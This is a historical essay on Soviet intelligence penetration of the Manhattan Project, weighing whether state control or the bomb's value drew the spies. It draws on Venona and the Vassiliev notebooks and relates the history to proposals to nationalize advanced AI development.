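# Soviet Espionage Against the Manhattan Project and Whether State Programs Attract Spies

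## The question and the wartime atomic project

The Manhattan Project was the American program that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. The US Army ran it in secret from 1942. *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010), the US Department of Energy's official history, puts its cost at about $2.2 billion by the end of the war. Soviet intelligence had agents inside the project at several sites, who passed on information about the bomb's design and the factories that made the explosive material. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

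People now cite the case in arguments about artificial intelligence. Some propose that the US government take over the development of the most advanced AI systems, or merge the companies' efforts into one national project. One objection is that this would attract foreign spies. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) predicts that a US national project would "likely alarm other nations", which might see it as a Manhattan Project for AI. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper against racing to build superhuman AI, cites the Soviet spies as a reason to doubt that even a top-secret project can keep its secrets. These are separate claims, and the history could support one without supporting the other.

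### Three claims and a rival explanation

A state strategic program is work that a government funds, directs and keeps secret because it expects the work to bring a decisive military or political advantage. The belief that such programs attract spies combines three claims, each of which needs different evidence.

The targeting claim is that once a technology becomes a state strategic program, rival governments assign more intelligence officers to it, start sooner, and rank it higher in their tasking (the orders that tell those officers what to collect). The access claim is that, for the same effort, spies get into a state program more often than they would get into a private one. The custody claim is that military custody, meaning the armed forces' control of a program's sites, staff and secrets, increases rivals' effort or success more than civilian government control would.

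Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note on merging Western work on artificial general intelligence, concludes that a single project's model weights would be harder to steal but that thieves would have a stronger motive to try. (Training produces these numbers, which make up an AI model, and anyone who copies them can run it.) A single project has fewer security systems to defend and can call on the government's best protection. But it may provoke earlier and more serious attacks, and if it grows large enough, it gives spies more people and buildings to target than the separate companies did. Forethought leaves open how these effects balance out. It also compares one project with several, which isn't quite the same as comparing a state project with private ones, since a government could run several.

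A simpler explanation than the targeting claim is that valuable technology draws spies whoever owns it. Governments take over technologies because they look decisive, so state control and value tend to arrive together, and the fact that Soviet spies went after a state program doesn't show which of the two drew them. The same problem comes up with AI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), that AI would become "the #1 priority of every intelligence agency in the world". He expected the targets to be private laboratories, and *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that foreign spies already pursue them.

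The timing of Soviet orders is the best way to separate the two explanations. If Moscow ordered its officers to collect on uranium before the American government had a serious program, the program's status can't have caused the order. If the orders came later, or became more urgent later, the targeting claim survives, but only weakly, because by then the bomb also looked more feasible and so more worth stealing. Because the program was secret, Soviet intelligence could react to Washington's commitment only after finding out about it, quite possibly through spies it already had. Targeting therefore depends on what the rival believes about a program, whatever its legal status. *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, a 2026 essay in the Cairo Review, makes a similar point about China, which might conclude that American AI companies belong to a national-security project while they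 are still privately owned.

A second test is to compare the atomic project with private targets of the same intelligence services in the same years. If Soviet officers tried just as hard to get into companies that made other useful things, state control explains little of their interest in the project. The routes the spies used to get in mainly help show whether state control made access easier. Some routes existed only because governments ran the project, such as conscription and the transfer of staff from an ally. Others, such as friendships among physicists and the politics of university towns, would have existed under any owner.

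### What there was to steal

When a neutron strikes the nucleus of a uranium atom, the nucleus can split, a process called fission. Fission releases energy and usually about two more neutrons, which can split other nuclei. In a large enough lump of the right material, called a critical mass, this chain reaction grows until the lump explodes. None of this was secret. Chemists in Berlin discovered fission at the end of 1938, and within weeks physicists were discussing it at an open conference in Washington.

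The hard part was obtaining the material. Only uranium-235, about one atom in 140 of natural uranium, sustains the reaction that a bomb needs. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which is chemically identical and very slightly heavier, so the two can be separated only by that small difference in weight. In 1940, Gosling notes, a single laboratory instrument would have needed twenty-seven thousand years to separate one gram. American researchers worked on four methods. One used magnets to bend a stream of charged uranium atoms. Gaseous diffusion pushed uranium gas through a barrier with millions of microscopic holes per square inch, thermal diffusion used heat, and centrifuges spun the gas. The project's leaders dropped the centrifuge in November 1942 because its parts kept failing, and by early 1945 they were running the other three in combination.

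Plutonium offered a way to avoid separating uranium-235 from uranium-238. In a nuclear reactor, then called a pile, some of the plentiful uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium, which undergoes fission even more readily than uranium-235. Because plutonium is a different element, chemists can extract it from the used uranium without the machinery needed to sort atoms by weight.

An atomic bomb has to keep its material below critical mass until it is used, then make it critical very fast. The gun-type bomb does this by firing one piece of uranium into another. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the weapons, also planned a plutonium gun, until tests showed that plutonium made in a reactor contains an isotope, plutonium-240, that gives off neutrons spontaneously. Those neutrons would have started the reaction early and melted the two pieces before they met. On 17 July 1944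 the laboratory gave up the plutonium gun, which left implosion as the only way to use what the plutonium factories would make. In an implosion bomb, ordinary explosives surround a ball of plutonium and squeeze it from all sides at once until it is dense enough to go critical. The squeeze has to be almost perfectly even, which required specially shaped charges called lenses. The bomb also needed an initiator, a small device containing polonium that supplied neutrons to start the reaction.

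A spy in 1944 had nothing to gain from the principle of fission. The valuable secrets were factory knowledge and the implosion design. Factory knowledge, such as what the diffusion barrier was made of or how to keep a pile running, was extensive and spread across many plants and firms, while the implosion design was compact enough for a single well-placed person at Los Alamos to understand most of it. Failures were also worth knowing about, because a rival who learned that the plutonium gun didn't work could skip it.

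### How control passed to the Army

The American government became involved in the bomb gradually. In 1939 and 1940, university laboratories did most of the work on uranium and private foundations paid for most of it. This was the closest the American effort came to having a private phase.

| Date | Who was in charge | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| October 1939 | Advisory Committee on Uranium | President Roosevelt sets up a committee of civilians and officers under Lyman Briggs, head of the National Bureau of Standards. The first government money, $6,000, follows in February 1940. |
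| June 1940 | National Defense Research Committee | The science administrator Vannevar Bush takes over the uranium committee, removes its military members and blocks further publication on uranium. |
| 1941 | Office of Scientific Research and Development | Bush's new civilian office, which reports directly to the President, takes over the uranium work. |
| June 1942 | Civilian office and Army together | Colonel James Marshall of the Army Corps of Engineers receives the job of building the factories. |
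| 13 August 1942 | Manhattan Engineer District | The Army creates a special district for the bomb, with its first headquarters in New York. |
| 17 September 1942 | The same district, under Leslie Groves | Groves, the engineer who had built the Pentagon, takes command of the whole project. |
| Spring 1943 | No change | Los Alamos opens in New Mexico under the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. |
| 19 August 1943 | No change | The Quebec Agreement commits Britain and the United States to pool their work. |
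| 1 January 1947 | Atomic Energy Commission | A civilian agency replaces the Army. |

"Manhattan District" was the name of the Army unit. According to the American Institute of Physics' *Manhattan Project records*, "Manhattan Project" also covers the scientific and political side of the effort.

Comparing these dates with Soviet orders requires deciding when the work became a state strategic program, and the record allows several answers. A committee with $6,000 hardly qualifies. In May 1941 a panel of the National Academy of Sciences still couldn't promise a bomb before 1945, and a second panel in July saw no immediate applications. Minds changed because of a July 1941 report by the MAUD Committee, a group of scientists whom the British government had asked whether a bomb was possible. The report said that about ten kilograms of uranium-235 would be enough and that a bomb could be ready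 in roughly two years. Roosevelt told Bush in October to move as fast as possible, and on 19 January 1942 he approved Bush's report with a handwritten "OK". Gosling thinks the essential pieces were in place by then, though the President did not approve the full-scale factories until December 1942. The winter of 1941–42 seems the fairest date. It is also an awkward one, because informed people came to believe in those same months that the bomb would work, and that belief raised both the project's perceived value and its status as a state program.

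The start of the Army's custody is easier to date, though not exactly. It is usually put at August 1942, but Roosevelt had agreed to involve the Army in October 1941, and Army officers were attending the uranium section's meetings from March 1942. Secrecy began earlier. *Security and the Manhattan Project*, a US government history by the National Counterintelligence Center, traces it to refugee physicists who tried in 1939 to persuade their colleagues to stop publishing. By the summer of 1940 the civilian committee required clearances for its employees and compartmentalization, which means giving workers only the information their own tasks require. The program was already secret when the Army took it over, and this limits how much the Army's custody can explain about what followed.

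Security was one reason for bringing in the Army. The Corps of Engineers knew how to build huge factories, and according to the National Counterintelligence Center, the scientists in charge also believed that no other organization was as well prepared to keep secrets in wartime. They expected military custody to keep spies out, which is the opposite of the custody claim about access.

### Who did the work, and where

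Most people on the project were civilians. The Army bought the land, guarded it and signed the contracts, while companies and universities did nearly everything else. The project employed about 125,000 people at its peak. Well over 600,000 worked on it in all, according to the National Park Service's *Science & Engineering of the Manhattan Project*.

Oak Ridge, in eastern Tennessee, separated uranium-235 in magnetic, gaseous diffusion and thermal diffusion plants, and had a trial reactor for plutonium. The Tennessee Eastman Corporation operated the magnetic plant. The Army had planned a town of about 13,000 people there, but by September 1945 it had 75,000. Hanford, on the Columbia River in Washington State, produced plutonium in three large reactors. The chemical company DuPont designed, built and ran Hanford for one dollar above its costs, promised to leave the bomb business after the war,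 and offered its patents to the government. Scientists at the University of Chicago worked out how the reactors should operate, while Columbia University studied gaseous diffusion and Berkeley developed the magnetic method. Companies held many of the state's secrets, which complicates any simple contrast between state and private targets.

Los Alamos was much smaller and held the compact secrets, and it was also where the military had the least control. Groves and Oppenheimer initially planned to put the scientists in uniform. Robert Bacher and Isidor Rabi, two physicists Oppenheimer badly wanted to recruit, objected that a chain of command was a poor way to do science. Groves signed a letter promising that the laboratory would stay civilian through 1943, and it never became military. The University of California held the contract for staff and supplies, Oppenheimer directed the research,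 and the Army ran the post and its security. Groves also accepted Oppenheimer's proposal that scientists inside the fence be free to exchange ideas. At Oak Ridge, by contrast, many workers learned what they had been making when they heard radio reports about Hiroshima.

Two groups of people worked on the Manhattan Project only because governments ran it. The Army drafted men with technical skills into the Special Engineer Detachment and sent them to whichever sites needed workers. At least two of them spied for the Soviet Union. The other group came from Britain. According to the Atomic Archive's text of the *Quebec Agreement* (1943), Roosevelt and Winston Churchill agreed to work together because the project would go faster "if all available British and American brains and resources are pooled". A British delegation reached Columbia late in 1943, and more British scientists joined Los Alamos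 from the beginning of 1944. The agreement gave one member of the delegation, the German-born physicist Klaus Fuchs, access to the American project. He had started spying for the Soviet Union in Britain before the agreement existed, so his case supports the access claim but gives little support to the targeting claim.

### The Soviet services

The KGB and the GRU both spied on the project. The KGB was the Soviet civilian foreign intelligence service, which had other names during the war but is best known by this later one. The GRU was the intelligence arm of the Soviet military. Each ran its own atomic spies, so there are two sets of orders and agents to compare with the American dates.

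Both services worked for a wartime ally of the United States. Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, and the United States entered the war on the same side that December. Soviet diplomats and trade officials lived and worked openly in American cities. Washington and London nevertheless kept the bomb secret from the Soviet Union. The project's security system was aimed mainly at the Axis powers, although the National Counterintelligence Center records that the project's leaders assumed Germany, Japan and "even the Soviet Union" would sooner or later hear of the work and try to spy on it.

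According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Espionage* (2014), the Soviet Union, then an ally, infiltrated the project, and the enemy powers did not. Germany also had strong reason to want the project's secrets, and its own uranium program had stalled. If being a state program had been enough to let spies in, German spies should have got in too. Soviet success must therefore have depended partly on something the Soviet Union had and Germany lacked.

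## What Soviet intelligence records show about when the bomb became a target

Only parts of the Soviet orders on atomic spying are public. Historians know them mainly from cables that American codebreakers deciphered and from notes that a Russian journalist copied from KGB files.

### Venona and the Vassiliev notebooks

The Venona codebreaking program worked on cables that looked like ordinary Soviet diplomatic business but turned out to be exchanged with Pavel Fitin, the head of KGB foreign intelligence (Haynes and Klehr, *Venona*, 2017). One of the first cables to yield readable text, a 1944 message from New York, showed that Soviet spies were inside the atomic project. The US government released about 2,900 translations in 1995 and 1996, according to the CIA's *Selected Venona Messages*.

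Many of the decrypted Venona cables are fragments. In the Wilson Center's *Venona London KGB*, a cable of 1 September 1941 opens with material from a source called "Leaf", and then 185 code groups are missing. The NSA's *New York KGB Station ▬ Moscow Center Cables, 1941-42* (2010) has only one message from New York for all of 1941, and its readable part covers little more than a meeting in someone's apartment. The GRU's American traffic in the Wilson Center's *Venona USA GRU* is also very fragmentary. If Venona contains no early order about uranium, we can conclude almost nothing from that, because the codebreakers could read so little from those years.

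Alexander Vassiliev, who had left the KGB in 1990 to become a journalist, gained access to its archive when its Russian successor hired him for a series of books with Western authors. Haynes and Klehr (2009), in *Alexander Vassiliev's Notebooks*, recount that from early 1994 to early 1996 he could copy documents by hand but not photocopy them. He saw the first volume, which runs to the end of 1945, of the file on Enormous, the KGB's code name for the Anglo-American bomb project and for the Soviet effort to spy on it. Communist officers in the service threatened him, and he left Russia in 1996. Fearing a search at the airport, he left the notebooks behind, and friends later sent them to London by courier. The English translation of the notebook on the bomb, Vassiliev (2007), is the fullest public record of what KGB headquarters wanted to know and when.

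Nobody outside the Russian service can compare Vassiliev's notes with the originals. Haynes and Klehr, who wrote a book with Vassiliev and so aren't neutral, think the notes are genuine, partly because they include Venona cables with the missing passages filled in. The atomic material passes some checks of this kind. The CIA lists a New York cable of 15 June 1944 about a report from Fuchs, and Vassiliev copied a cable with the same date and subject. Years before the notebooks came out, the journalist Burrell quoted a KGB memorandum by Fitin on who supplied the first atomic documents, and Vassiliev's version matches it almost word for word.

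Selective copying is a bigger worry than forgery. The web page *Alexander Vassiliev*, on a site that defends the accused spy Alger Hiss, criticizes Vassiliev for copying unsystematically and often taking down only extracts. That criticism has some force for dating the start of Soviet interest, because the first document he copied from the Enormous volume is on page 25, and he left no notes on the pages before it.

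Vassiliev also saw none of the GRU's own files. Some GRU documents are in a large Russian collection on the Soviet bomb, which Zhang (2023) uses alongside KGB papers in *The role of intelligence in the creation of the first samples*. But Russian officials decide which documents to release. The foreign intelligence service timed one recent release for the nuclear industry's 80th anniversary, according to TASS's *Russian intelligence declassifies batch of documents related to Soviet atomic project* (2025).

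### The first reports and the first questions

The table sets the main dates from these records beside the stages of government control.

| Date | Soviet intelligence | The bomb project |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 1940 | Moscow asks for information on nuclear weapons work in Britain and the United States | Civilian committees in both countries are studying uranium |
| 10 August 1941 | The GRU in London reports a meeting with Fuchs | Britain's MAUD report is a few weeks old, and Washington has not committed itself |
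| 24 November 1941 | The KGB in New York reports a new explosive "of enormous power" | Roosevelt has told Bush to move fast |
| 5 April 1942 | Moscow sends New York seven questions about uranium | Roosevelt has approved the program, which civilians still run |
| 28 November 1942 | Moscow orders London to get more material immediately | Groves has been in command for ten weeks |
| 11 August 1943 | The KGB makes the bomb the main priority of its scientific officers in Britain and America | The Army's Manhattan District is a year old |
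| 5 November 1944 | Fitin approves a plan that criticizes New York's results | Los Alamos is working on implosion |
| August 1945 | Fitin puts the bomb at the forefront of intelligence work | American planes have bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki |

The 1940 date is the least certain because Zhang cites no document for that order. The order also produced little at first. An agent's report from early 1941 mentioned the discovery of uranium-235 in the United States, which Soviet physicists could have read about in journals. If the order was real, it supports the view that valuable technology attracts spies whoever owns it, since neither government had yet decided to build a bomb.

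The evidence is much better from the summer of 1941, and it comes from Britain. On 10 August the GRU's London office cabled Moscow that one of its officers had met Fuchs two days earlier. Codebreakers could not recover about ninety groups of the text. The rest, in the CIA's copy, mentions Birmingham, where Fuchs worked; a plan to send material to Canada for industrial production; the German physicist Werner Heisenberg; and an explosion measured in tons of dynamite. The cable passed on a spy's report, and no order requesting it survives.

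The KGB had its own source close to the British cabinet, John Cairncross, who was private secretary to the minister Lord Hankey. Hankey chaired a committee that supervised the British atomic work, as the historian John Earl Haynes explains in the Nuclear Museum's *John Earl Haynes’s Interview* (2017). Cairncross was probably the "Leaf" of the September cable, because his cover name in Vassiliev's notes is "Liszt", and Russians spell the composer's name the same way as *list*, their word for leaf.

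By early October 1941, according to Zhang, the KGB knew of British officials' discussions about uranium, including their estimates of the bomb's power and critical mass, details of the diffusion method, and a decision to start on a British plant at once. These were largely the MAUD Committee's findings. Bush (1942) recalls in *Bush’s Letter to Roosevelt* that on 9 October he and Vice President Henry Wallace briefed the President on the British and American research. Soviet intelligence thus learned the British conclusions at about the same time as Roosevelt did.

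It is less clear whether Moscow had asked for these documents. Cairncross said that he had only helped the Soviet Union in its fight against Hitler, but Fitin credited him in his memorandum with the first valuable papers on the bomb. According to Coldspur's blog post *Sonia and the Quebec Agreement*, his deliveries followed a questionnaire on atomic weapons that Moscow supposedly sent out in the summer of 1941, which would make them an early case of deliberate targeting. Nothing in the Enormous file, at least as Vassiliev copied it, confirms the questionnaire.

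The earliest item he did copy was gossip from New York. A physician with Communist friends had heard from an assistant to the chemist Harold Urey that Urey was in London working on a tremendous explosive. The remaining problem, supposedly, was how to get the airplane more than 200 miles away before the bomb went off. Headquarters guessed that the substance was uranium-235, which suggests it already had other information, and asked its London station to check through Cairncross. He couldn't find out why Urey had come.

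A second piece of gossip led Moscow to send New York its first detailed order on record. In March 1942 Clarence Hiskey, a chemist at Columbia University, told an acquaintance on the way to the subway that he was working on a bomb that could destroy the city. Hiskey regretted it at once and swore him to silence, but the acquaintance was a KGB agent and wrote a report. On 5 April Moscow replied that Hiskey had exaggerated but that the work was real and "of great interest to us". It asked how the Americans separated uranium-235, how far the bomb research had got, who was designing the bomb and where, how it would detonate, how workers protected themselves from radiation, what the Germans were doing, and what was known about industrial production.

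Haynes describes a message from those months as making uranium a leading priority for New York. The text of 5 April is milder. Its questions are almost entirely technical, and none concerns the American government's plans or the Army's role. The question about Germany fits an order that, according to Zhang, the GRU gave its officers the same year to list the German institutions and scientists working on uranium. German forces were then advancing toward the Volga, and Moscow wanted to know about the weapon wherever anyone might be building it.

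The custody claim, that military control draws more spying, can't explain any of this. The GRU heard from Fuchs a year before the Army created the Manhattan District, and Moscow sent its seven questions to New York four months before the District was created. The broader targeting claim fits the timing better. Apart from Zhang's undocumented order of 1940, Soviet interest came after the British government had taken up the work, and the questions to New York followed Roosevelt's approval by eleven weeks. Vassiliev's notes also show two KGB officials stating the motive directly. In February 1944 they told their minister that the effort had begun at the end of 1941 because agents reported that Britain and America were "pouring their major scientific and material resources" into uranium.

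According to this account, government commitment convinced the KGB that the bomb was worth pursuing. But the officials wrote more than two years after the event, and they overstated what Washington was doing in 1941. The Nuclear Museum notes that in December of that year, the American uranium committee allotted $400,000 to the physicist Ernest Lawrence for one of the separation methods. The KGB responded to an impression of enormous effort that it got from British documents and talkative scientists. A company spending heavily on the same research might have made a similar impression, though no company was doing so.

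### The Soviet program's own demand for secrets

For most of 1942, the bomb was one of many subjects Soviet intelligence followed. KGB chief Lavrentiy Beria had not acted on a 1941 proposal to collect more intelligence on it and consult Soviet physicists. Zhang thinks Beria feared a quarrel with Britain, while History Today's *Radioactive Leak* says he suspected a trick to waste Soviet money. Beria's office drafted a report to Stalin in March 1942 but didn't send it until 6 October.

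By then the Soviet Union had started its own small uranium program, under a decree of 28 September. On 27 November the physicist Igor Kurchatov, who was about to become its scientific director, finished his first review of the stolen papers and concluded that the country was behind in every part of the field. The next day Moscow ordered its London station to get more material immediately. According to Vassiliev's notes on the order, Moscow's reason was that the leadership was interested and intended "to reach a decision of national importance".

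The first urgent Soviet order went to London and gave a Soviet reason, though it came soon after the US Army's arrival and Groves's takeover in September. Someone who had only the American dates could misread that timing. The Soviet program now had scientists who needed particular answers, and Kurchatov went on to tell intelligence officers which technical details he was missing. A rival without its own bomb program would have had much less use for the dimensions of a diffusion plant.

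The Western state programs still influenced Soviet espionage indirectly. Reports about them helped persuade Soviet leaders to start their own program, which then needed more intelligence from its spies.

In August 1943 the KGB told its scientific intelligence officers in Britain and the United States to make the bomb their main priority. On the same day Fitin complained to his minister that results were still poor, especially in America. He partly blamed the GRU, which was approaching the same small circle of scientists, including Oppenheimer. Fitin wanted to take over all the GRU's atomic agents, and he argued that uranium wasn't exclusively a defense matter and would matter most after the war. His argument was self-serving, but it shows that the bomb's military character, if anything, made it harder for him to get sole charge of the spying.

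The Army's building program did change Soviet orders, because concentrating the work gave officers specific places to target, which the scattered university research of 1941 had not. In February 1944, KGB officials proposed placing agents around Knoxville, near the Oak Ridge factories, and around Santa Fe, near Los Alamos. They also proposed Nashville, well over a hundred miles from Oak Ridge. The KGB knew roughly where the sites were but had few people who could get near them.

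### Flerov and the missing papers

A rival can infer from secrecy itself that something valuable is going on. The standard example is Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist known for his work on spontaneous fission. In the spring of 1942, he noticed that articles on nuclear fission had stopped appearing in Western journals. He concluded that the work had become secret because it had military uses, and he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb program.

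The letter's reasoning was good, but how much it changed is harder to say. According to *Soviet nuclear espionage in the USA during world War II*, it persuaded Stalin after he had doubted his own spies. But that article also puts Andrei Sakharov in charge of Soviet radar research, which is unlikely given that he was only 24 in 1945, so it isn't a reliable source on Stalin's decisions. Zhang gives more weight to other people and documents. Sergei Kaftanov, the science representative on the State Defence Committee, had obtained a captured German officer's notebook with calculations for an atomic bomb, and the deputy leader Vyacheslav Molotov supported the physicists.

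Soviet intelligence didn't need the clue, because the KGB had had the main British findings since the previous autumn. It sent its questions to New York no later than the month Flerov wrote. If Flerov's letter had any effect, it was on leaders who had to decide whether to believe the spies.

Other Soviet scientists had access to the same journals but did not draw Flerov's conclusion. In May 1942 the GRU asked the Academy of Sciences whether the foreign work could lead to a weapon. The Academy answered that it had no information on the state of nuclear physics abroad and thought a military use unlikely during the war. Flerov saw the gap in the literature as significant because he knew the field closely and was waiting for results that never came, but he could not tell from it which country was ahead, or by how much.

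The Army also did not cause the gap in publications. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* recounts that a committee of the National Research Council controlled publication from the spring of 1940, more than two years before Groves took command. A private laboratory that suddenly stopped publishing in a busy field would have given a competitor the same hint.

Later in the war, KGB officers did treat security measures as evidence of importance. In 1944 they linked Oppenheimer's special protection to the importance of his work. In June 1945 the Soviet Academy invited foreign scientists to an anniversary celebration, and Winston Churchill stopped eight of the British invitees from going. A comment Vassiliev copied from the file called the absence of British and American atomic scientists "an additional confirmation" of how much Enormous meant to their governments. By then the KGB had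 agents at Los Alamos, and the restrictions strengthened a belief it already held.

### Three years of failed recruitment in America

Moscow's orders alone did not get the KGB any spies in the American project by 1943. Haynes recounts that Moscow sent its New York station the names of leading American scientists, taken from Cairncross's information about the delegation to London, and told the station to see which of them it could recruit. The station never made successful contact with any of them. Haynes calls 1941 to 1943 barren years for the KGB in America.

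Hiskey looked like the easiest target, since he was a Communist and had already talked. The KGB spent more than three years trying to reach him. It hoped to use his old acquaintance to place another agent, a physicist at a rubber company, in the Chicago laboratory where Hiskey now worked. Later it decided to send someone with a letter of introduction from a Communist official's wife. The New York station proposed two messengers, and Moscow rejected both, one because he was under surveillance and the other because he had other work. The station paid $200 for a trip at the end of 1944 but had no results by the following March. In July 1945 it was planning to try the acquaintance again. Haynes explains that the KGB didn't know the GRU had recruited Hiskey first and told him to ignore anyone else.

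Oppenheimer gave the KGB no more than Hiskey did. In January 1943 headquarters thought recruiting him was impossible. A year later it was hopeful again because he was supposedly a secret Party member with a friendly attitude, and it listed several people who might approach him. He rejected every approach that Haynes knows of. The KGB still listed him as a target in the autumn of 1945.

The physicist Boris Podolsky, who had written a famous paper on quantum mechanics with Albert Einstein, volunteered information himself. He gave Soviet diplomats a memorandum on gaseous diffusion and wanted a scientific post in the Soviet Union. Moscow had enough theorists and wanted someone inside the American project, so it told its officers in New York to keep him in the United States, get him a suitable job and hint at payment. He had no interest in that kind of work, and by November 1943 headquarters had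 decided that he cared only about money. Venona could have revealed little of this. The NSA's decryption of a New York cable from that August contains his cover name, "Kvant", and the word "Enormous", among long stretches of missing text.

Britain supplied most of what the KGB knew about the American bomb project. The KGB's main source there was a scientist code-named "Eric", working on the British project in Cambridge. The two governments exchanged technical reports, so he could read American results in Cambridge, where the U.S. Army's guards could not protect them. In 1944 a colleague leaving for Canada lent him the key to the library that held the reports, and the KGB copied the key.

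The new plan Fitin approved in November 1944 listed one agent whom New York had recruited for Enormous since the work began, an engineer without much access. The station's prospects were improving by then, for reasons that had little to do with Moscow's list of scientists. Fuchs had arrived from Britain with the GRU's approval, and Theodore Hall, a physicist at Los Alamos, had just gone looking for a Soviet official to talk to. That summer, an unknown person had left a secret document on the bomb at the Soviet consulate. Headquarters was furious that New York hadn't tried to identify him, and accused the station of leaving the whole problem "to chance".

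These failures make it risky to measure Soviet effort by counting spies. The KGB already wanted American atomic secrets in 1942 but mostly couldn't get them in the United States. If it had as many as five agents on the project by early 1945, its effort had not necessarily grown in proportion.

### How high the bomb ranked before Hiroshima

The 1943 plan made the bomb the "main priority" only for officers on the scientific and technical side, one section of a service that also collected political secrets and watched Russian émigrés. Even in that section, the bomb hadn't overtaken everything else in practice. In March 1945 the New York station wrote to Moscow that it needed, at a minimum, as much good material on the bomb as it already had on aviation and radar.

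The KGB was also short of staff. According to a plan from the autumn of 1945, it had done no scientific spying in the western United States, which included both Berkeley and Hanford, since the start of 1944 because it had no officers there whom it could trust with the job. At home, Kurchatov complained to Beria, in a letter that seems to date from 1944, that Soviet uranium work was still "completely unsatisfactory". Soviet leaders were interested in the bomb well before Hiroshima, but they weren't yet committing resources to it as if it might decide the country's future.

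Soviet intelligence also followed the bomb project less closely than one might expect. Fuchs told his courier in June 1945 that the first test would take place around 10 July. In the records Vassiliev copied, Moscow's question to New York about the test is dated 7 August, the day after Hiroshima, and Soviet intelligence learned the details of that bombing from an American press conference. Three weeks later, headquarters complained that New York had never properly understood how much the leadership cared about the subject. Officials were surely protecting themselves to some extent after an embarrassment, though Moscow had made similar complaints in 1944.

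Then the orders changed quickly. In August Fitin wrote that the bomb's use put the problem "at the forefront of our intelligence work". The autumn plan called for new scientific stations in San Francisco, Canada, France and Germany, and for five physicists and chemists to join the KGB department in charge. It also proposed sending fifteen young Soviet scientists to study in the West, partly to prepare them for intelligence work.

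This is about the best evidence in the records for separating the effect of a project's value from the effect of its ownership. The Manhattan Project was under the same general, in the same Army, and at the same guarded sites in September 1945 as in July, but everyone now knew the bomb worked. The end of the war complicates the comparison, since it freed Soviet officers for other tasks and made the United States look more like a rival than an ally. Even so, the KGB's largest planned expansion of atomic spying came within weeks of Hiroshima, three years after the Army took control.

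## Who the spies were and how they got inside

By the autumn of 1945, when the KGB planned its expansion, at least six people inside the American project had spied for the Soviet Union. None of them was on the list of leading scientists that Moscow had sent to New York. The table also includes Allan Nunn May, who worked on the allied project in Canada, and Clarence Hiskey, whose dealings with the GRU are harder to establish.

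| Spy | Site | Employer | Service | How it began | First Soviet link | What he passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klaus Fuchs | Columbia, then Los Alamos | British mission | GRU, then KGB | Volunteered through German Communists | Before he joined the American project | Gaseous diffusion theory, implosion design |
| Theodore Hall | Los Alamos | University, then Army | KGB | Volunteered | After | Reports on the laboratory and other sites, implosion |
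| David Greenglass | Los Alamos | Army | KGB | Recruited through his wife | After | Sketches of lens molds, names of staff |
| Oscar Seborer | Oak Ridge, then Los Alamos | Army | KGB, perhaps GRU earlier | Recruited through a family friend | Uncertain | Mostly unknown |
| George Koval | Oak Ridge, then Dayton, Ohio | Army | GRU | Sent as a trained agent | Before | Plant layouts, polonium production |
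| Russell McNutt | New York | Contractor (Kellex) | KGB | Recruited through Julius Rosenberg | Uncertain; active by February 1944 | Drawings of the diffusion plant |
| Allan Nunn May | Montreal, with visits to Chicago | British project | GRU | Recruited | Probably after | A general report, uranium samples |
| Clarence Hiskey | Columbia, then Chicago | University | GRU | Recruited | Uncertain | Uncertain |

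### Fuchs and the courier who lost him

Fuchs was a German Communist who had fled to Britain from the Nazis. The GRU recruited him in August 1941 on the recommendation of a senior German Communist, according to a KGB letter that Vassiliev copied from the Enormous file (*Translation of original notes from KGB archival files*, 2007). Fuchs had apparently made the first move by telling a Party contact that he knew something Moscow would want. In his 1950 written confession, he said he had turned to the Communists because the Social Democrats failed to stop Hitler. He also described keeping one part of himself for friendship with his colleagues and another for spying on them.

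The same KGB letter says that Fuchs worked out of conviction but would not refuse a gift of money. A year later, in February 1945, he refused $1,000 from his courier, saying that the Soviet Union needed it more.

Fuchs reached New York with the British mission in the autumn of 1943. *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a report by Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, counts him among three British scientists who had complete access to the gaseous diffusion work at Columbia, but Fuchs complained at the time that the Americans were withholding information. The KGB took him over from the GRU and gave him a courier, the chemist Harry Gold, who first met him on 5 February 1944. By late March Fuchs had handed over about fifty pages.

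The KGB then lost contact with Fuchs. He missed a meeting on 5 August, Gold missed the next one, and Fuchs missed the one after that. Gold went to Fuchs's apartment and heard that he had left for England, but he had gone to Los Alamos with other members of the British mission. The KGB learned this only in November, when Gold visited Fuchs's sister in Massachusetts and she mentioned that her brother had telephoned from a business trip to Chicago.

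Gold and Fuchs finally met again in February 1945, at the home of Fuchs's sister. Fuchs brought notes on his work and asked that they meet near Los Alamos as rarely as possible. At their next meeting, in June, Fuchs handed over a large batch of material, apparently including the design of the device for the July test.

The project's British and American managers, not Moscow, sent Fuchs to the laboratory where he did the most damage. Moscow had told New York to treat him as a major agent, but at the time of the move his handlers thought he was on the other side of the Atlantic.

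### Hall looks for a Russian

Theodore Hall grew up in New York, the son of a furrier, and graduated in physics from Harvard at 18. He had been a member of the Young Communist League and had done some union organizing as a student. In October 1944, just after turning 19, he came home on leave from Los Alamos intending to talk to a Soviet official.

He didn't know any. He tried a company that distributed Soviet films, whose director refused to discuss anything military and sent him to Sergei Kurnakov, a war commentator for a Russian-language newspaper. Kurnakov, who also worked for the KGB, wrote up their conversation the same day. His account is the most detailed record of why any of these people became a spy.

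They talked politics for almost an hour before Hall, who had started biting his nails, came to the point. Kurnakov asked Hall why he should reveal American secrets, and Hall answered that the Soviet Union was "the only country that could be trusted with such a terrible thing". Since nobody could take the bomb away from the other countries, he thought the Soviet Union should at least know about it and follow the experiments, so that it would not come to a peace conference as "a power subjected to blackmail".

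Hall then took out a written report. Kurnakov feared an FBI trap but accepted the report. His wife carried it out of the apartment while he walked around outside to draw off anyone watching. When no Soviet official had appeared after several days, Hall sent a friend from Harvard, Saville Sax, to the consulate with another copy. Sax's mother, who worked for a war relief charity, had given him a vice consul's name. The New York station told Moscow that handing over the report had originally been Sax's idea.

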